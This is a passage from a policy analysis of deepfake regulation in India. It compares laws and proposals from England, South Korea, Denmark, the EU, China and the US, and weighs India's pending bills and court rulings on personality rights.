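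Making it an offence to request such an image, as England does, would be particularly useful in India. X users who told Grok to undress women in photographs could have argued that the software made the pictures. That argument would be irrelevant if the request itself were an offence. The English offence is only ten months old, so it is too early to judge whether it deters anyone.

South Korea's law on sexual crimes has punished people who make sexual deepfakes since 2020, but at first prosecutors had to prove that the maker meant to distribute them. The National Assembly removed that requirement in September 2024, after a scandal over deepfakes of schoolgirls and students on the messaging app Telegram. Making or distributing a sexual deepfake can now lead to up to seven years in prison, and knowingly possessing or watching one can lead to up to three.

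South Korean police recorded 180 cases of deepfake sexual crime in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. The rise does not show that the law failed, because the stricter version applied only from late 2024 and the scandal must have led many more victims to come forward. Police caught 682 suspects in 2024, which shows that they can find offenders when they make it a priority.

Of those suspects, 548 were teenagers. If Indian offenders are similarly young, a law that relied on long prison terms would mostly affect schoolboys, and judges might be reluctant to apply it. Parliament would need to set lighter penalties for children, and schools would need to tell pupils that making these images is a crime.

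There is a strong case for punishing someone who makes a sexual deepfake, even if nobody else has seen it. A realistic file can leak, and its owner can use it for blackmail at any time. Once it is published, the harm is very hard to undo. A reasonable objection is that the law does not punish people for sexual fantasies or private drawings, and that searching someone's phone for deepfakes is a serious intrusion. The case is much weaker for other deepfakes. An offence of making any false video of a politician would cover a great deal of satire. It would also be open to challenge, since falsehood alone is not one of the constitutional grounds for restricting speech.

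An offence of making a deepfake would probably have changed little in India's best-known cases. The makers of the Mandanna video and the "Babydoll Archi" persona both published their work, and police arrested them under existing law. The new offence would mainly help women whose cases never become public because they discover the image early or because someone is using it to threaten them.

### A right over one's own face and voice

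India has no statute that gives people a general right over their likeness. Courts have built "personality rights" from privacy, copyright and trademark law and from earlier judgments, mostly in cases brought by celebrities.

On 12 August 2026, for example, the Delhi High Court issued an interim order in favour of the film actress Khushi Kapoor (*Khushi Kapoor versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors*). Justice Jyoti Singh cited Kapoor's awards, her two million Instagram followers and her work for well-known brands. She found that Kapoor's name and image had "measurable commercial value" and that using them without permission also affected her privacy and dignity.

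The court's order shows how commercial this branch of law is. It covers 170 links, and the complaint about 152 of them was that someone was selling or licensing photographs or posters of Kapoor. Ten others led to pornographic or obscene material, six to AI-generated images and two to chatbots that imitated her.

Ordinary people, such as schoolteachers, usually have no brand contracts to show a judge. In January the Delhi High Court extended protection to Akira Nandan. Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* presents him as an example of a non-celebrity with a "noticeable presence" in entertainment. The ruling is only a small step towards protecting ordinary people, because most of them have no such presence.

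The teacher could rely on privacy instead, as the two YouTubers did. The judge in their case mentioned their following but did not make it a condition of relief. So part of what the present rules lack is certainty. An ordinary victim may well win in court, but she can't know that in advance from any statute, and a platform's lawyers have no clear rule to apply when they decide whether to remove a fake that is neither sexual nor obviously fraudulent.

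In 2025, Denmark's government proposed an amendment to the Copyright Act that would let any person object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire, parody and social criticism. The government planned for the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026. It is unclear whether it did, and even if so, it would be too recent to provide much evidence of how well it works.

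India should probably copy the exceptions along with the right, because politicians would use the right too. In Gadkari's case, Joshi reported, Meta's lawyer warned that some of the posts "may be fair". The judge agreed that the case was not about criticism and let the companies return to court over any "grey area". A statutory exception for satire would give companies a test to apply without a hearing. They would still have to decide whether a video is satire, and might remove it to avoid legal risk.

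A likeness right would be least helpful to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Small, fixed compensation that they could claim through a simple procedure would be worth more to them than the right to bring an expensive lawsuit in the High Court.

### Makers of downloadable tools

India's February rules bind intermediaries, and it is unsettled whether many AI generators count as intermediaries. A company that offers an image generator on its own website might qualify. A developer who publishes a model for people to download and run on their own computers fits the category much less well, because other people's content doesn't pass through the developer's computers.

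Courts have already started to act against AI generators. The Khushi Kapoor order restrained SeaArt, a Hong Kong company whose website generates images from prompts, and JanitorAI, an American company that hosts chatbots. According to Kapoor's complaint, SeaArt had a page of search results for AI images under her name. The judge did not need to decide whether either company was an intermediary, because a court can order anyone to stop violating someone's rights.

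The order protects only Kapoor, so another actress would have to bring her own case against SeaArt. The court told MeitY and the telecoms department to notify internet providers about the listed links within 36 hours. But people can often get around a provider's block with a virtual private network, which hides where a user is connecting from.

The European Union has banned the tools themselves. An amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, prohibits "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, and covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply this month, on 2 December. The Act's fines for prohibited practices reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

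Two features make this model relevant to India. The AI Act applies to companies that put a system on the EU market, whether or not they host other people's content, so a developer cannot escape the Act by showing that it isn't an intermediary. The Act's exemption for free and open-source AI systems does not cover banned practices, so publishing a nudification app's code for free does not exempt it from the ban.

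The ban is only days old, so nobody can say how well it works. It can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, and an anonymous developer abroad may ignore a fine. A ban is likely to work better against the businesses that bring these apps to ordinary users, such as app stores, advertising networks and payment companies. An Indian law could name these businesses directly. It would need to define the banned tools carefully to avoid covering ordinary photo software, because almost any capable image editor can be misused to undress someone.

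### Labels along the whole chain

India requires generators that qualify as intermediaries to mark their output, and large platforms to check what users upload. China's rules cover more of the stages in between. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the government issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September of that year:

1. The company that generates the content adds a visible label and hidden metadata.
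2. An app store asks whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, checks its labelling arrangements.
3. The user declares AI-made content when posting it.
4. The platform reads the metadata and labels the post as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be AI-made, depending on the evidence.

A platform in India must decide whether content is synthetic, although its detector may be little more accurate than guessing. China lets a platform show how strong the evidence is, so a user who sees "suspected" knows the label could be wrong. China also has a mandatory technical standard for marking synthetic content, which should help one company's software read another's marks. Its rules also cover text.

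China's internet regulator said in February 2026 that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show active enforcement, but not what share of AI content carries a label or how many of the removed items were lawful speech. Because of its censorship, China is also a poor guide to how the same powers would work under India's Constitution, even if the technical design is good.

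Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides duties differently from India's present rules. The provider of a generator must mark its output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, with a lighter duty for satire and art. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period for generators already on the market. People who make deepfakes for private purposes do not have to disclose them. The Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover Article 50.

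India could combine the EU's duty on providers to mark AI output with China's labels, which are graded by certainty. The first obligation would then fall on the company that knows its tool made the image. People could still strip out the marks, and a label would do nothing for a woman shown in a sexual deepfake. MeitY could probably introduce graded labels and a common metadata format through the IT Rules. It needs a new law from Parliament mainly to bind developers who are not intermediaries.

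### Is India's deadline stricter than America's?

The 48-hour limit in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, should be compared with India's two-hour limit for complaints. The American limit starts when the person shown in an intimate image, or someone acting for them, asks a platform to remove it. India's three-hour limit, which is often used for the comparison instead, starts with a court order or an official notice.

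| | India: official order | India: victim's complaint | US: victim's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 3 hours | 2 hours | 48 hours |
| Content | Anything unlawful | Intimate and morphed images, impersonation | Intimate images, real or synthetic |
| Must the platform look for copies? | Yes, exact copies on large platforms | Usually no express duty | Yes, reasonable efforts to find known identical copies |
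| Main sanction | Loss of safe harbour | Loss of safe harbour | Civil penalties from the Federal Trade Commission |

India's deadline for acting on victims' complaints is 24 times shorter than the American one and also covers impersonation. But under the American law, a victim's valid request obliges the platform to look for identical copies as well. In India, that duty mostly follows a court order or official notice, so a teacher who gets a deepfake of herself removed by complaining may have to report each copy.

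The American sanction is easier to use in small cases too, because a regulator can seek a penalty without waiting for someone to sue over the image. The US law also makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake without consent, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult.

American platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process, so the 48-hour rule has applied for less than seven months. Free speech groups have criticised it because a false complaint carries no specific penalty and platforms have an incentive to remove whatever people report. The same objection applies to India's two-hour limit, which leaves even less time for review.

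India would do best to keep its short deadline for removing intimate images, add a search for exact copies when a victim complains, and allow more time for impersonation claims that might concern satire. MeitY could make most of these modest changes without a new Act, but it would need Parliament to create a proper scale of fines.

### Bills and committee proposals

The fullest Indian proposal is the Regulation of Deepfake Bill, 2024. Shrikant Shinde of the Shiv Sena, a party allied with the government, introduced it in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, according to the Parliament of India's *The Regulation of Deepfake Bill, 2024*. Although its title is dated 2024, the bill was introduced in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulation of Deepfake Bill including content moderation authority governance*.

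Shinde's bill would make it a crime to create or share a deepfake without consent or without a digital watermark in certain aggravated cases. According to Bar and Bench's *Private member Bill in Parliament proposes criminalisation of malicious deepfakes*, these include sexual images intended to humiliate or harass, deepfakes intended to cause violence or interfere with elections, and deepfakes used for fraud or identity theft.

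The bill would close the gap in the present rules on making deepfakes, but its wording about intention could let many offenders escape conviction. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake to gain followers, sell subscriptions or amuse himself may not intend to humiliate anyone. The English offence avoids this problem because it depends on whether the woman consented.

A more basic flaw is that the bill sets no prison term or fine. A new Deepfake Task Force would recommend penalties case by case, and the government would make rules about them. People should be able to know the maximum punishment for a crime in advance, and a body that also advises on national security and detection research is an odd choice to help set it. Parliament could easily fix this by writing the penalties into the bill.

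*How Should Deepfakes Be Regulated in India?*, by the Indian online safety organisation CyberPeace, praises Shinde's approach for combining prior consent, penalties, technical preparation and public education. Its praise for "penalties that actually work" seems premature, because the bill does not say what the penalties are.

A second bill reached the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, on 5 December 2025. It would amend the IT Act to punish online harassment, stalking, threats and deepfakes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Information Technology Act (No. 16 of 2025)*. The bill also includes safeguards, Digital Policy Alert reports. A review committee would assess complaints and protect satire, dissent, fair criticism and journalism, and an ombudsman would check whether legal action met constitutional standards. Police who misused the law would face discipline.

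The bill would also punish frivolous or malicious complaints. That could discourage a politician from using the law against a cartoonist, but it might also deter a woman who cannot prove who made an image of her. Limiting the penalty to knowingly false complaints would reduce this risk.

Both bills are private members' bills, which any member who is not a minister can introduce. Parliament has not passed one since 1970. In August 2026 a member of the ruling BJP planned to propose penalties for misusing deepfakes alongside age checks for children, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026). Adjournments kept the house from reaching the two private bills listed for 7 August, according to Hindustan Times' *Children under 13 could be barred from making accounts on social media* (2026). These bills are therefore more useful as drafts the ministry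 can borrow from than as signs of what will become law.

Parliamentary committees have asked for tougher measures in more general terms. The Home Affairs committee urged stronger action on deepfakes and misinformation in August 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Parliamentary Panel seeks crackdown on deepfakes, betting ads*. A year later, another committee welcomed compulsory labels and called for better coordination between ministries, The Week reported in *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026). In its reply to that committee, MeitY still described the labelling rules as draft amendments, which suggests it wrote the reply before February.

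The second committee also wanted the government to consider licensing people who create AI content. This is the weakest of the proposals. Anyone with a phone can make AI content, so a licensing system would cover hundreds of millions of people unless it defined creators very narrowly. It would also make independent satirists seek permission from the government they mock, and it would not stop swindlers and abusers, who would not apply for a licence.

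Few groups have taken a formal position on the promised consultation paper, since there is no text to respond to. On 9 July, S Krishnan said MeitY would begin discussions with different groups and start drafting, IAPP reported, but no detailed industry response appears to be public. Nasscom's and WITNESS's comments on the labelling rules suggest what the arguments will be about. Companies that build models and companies that host content will probably disagree about how to share the burden.

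### Should deepfakes come first?

The case for legislating on deepfakes first is that they already harm people in India and lawmakers understand the harm. Lawmakers can describe the wrongful act in a sentence, adapt a foreign statute and name the people who would benefit. Most of the women who reported deepfake abuse to the Meri Trustline helpline were not celebrities, so they are least able to use the remedies courts have developed for film stars. They should not have to wait while ministers work out how to regulate the most capable AI models, which may be very different by the time a bill passes.

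Platforms have also had the chance to regulate themselves. In 2026 investigators found paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms, and further research reported that AI-generated abusive advertisements were still appearing after that investigation, according to IAPP. A company has more opportunity to check an advertisement it is paid to run than an ordinary post.

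The opposing argument is that India already has more law on deepfakes than on any other AI risk. Deepfake victims can rely on labelling rules, takedown deadlines, criminal law and the courts. But if an automated system wrongly refuses someone a loan or a ration card, that person may have no right to an explanation and may never learn that software made the decision. Pattanaik's example is the widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice. In December 2025, the government itself named bias, discrimination, exclusion and limited transparency as possible harms of AI, according to EconoTimes.

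Cyberattacks are another competing priority. According to IAPP, IBM classified 26% of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated and put the average cost of a breach there at 255 million rupees. Labels and takedown orders would not prevent any of these breaches. The percentage is a rough guide at best, because IBM sells security services and "AI-generated" could mean anything from a phishing email to a fully automated attack.

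A law built around deepfakes could also have the wrong structure for other risks. It would mainly define kinds of content and place duties on platforms, and its regulator would hire content moderation experts. But dangerous capabilities in advanced models arise during development, before there is any content to remove, and discrimination by a bank's software involves no platform. Parliament rarely passes major technology laws, as the age of the IT Act shows, so a badly chosen structure could last for decades.

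This second argument is the stronger one about what a general AI law should contain, but it is a much weaker reason to delay help for deepfake victims. Parliament could make creating sexual deepfakes an offence without a general AI law, through a short bill amending the IT Act or the criminal code. Britain created its offence in a law mostly about data. The political danger is that ministers who had passed a popular bill on deepfakes might feel less pressure to finish the harder general AI law, which would protect people like the widow in Hyderabad.
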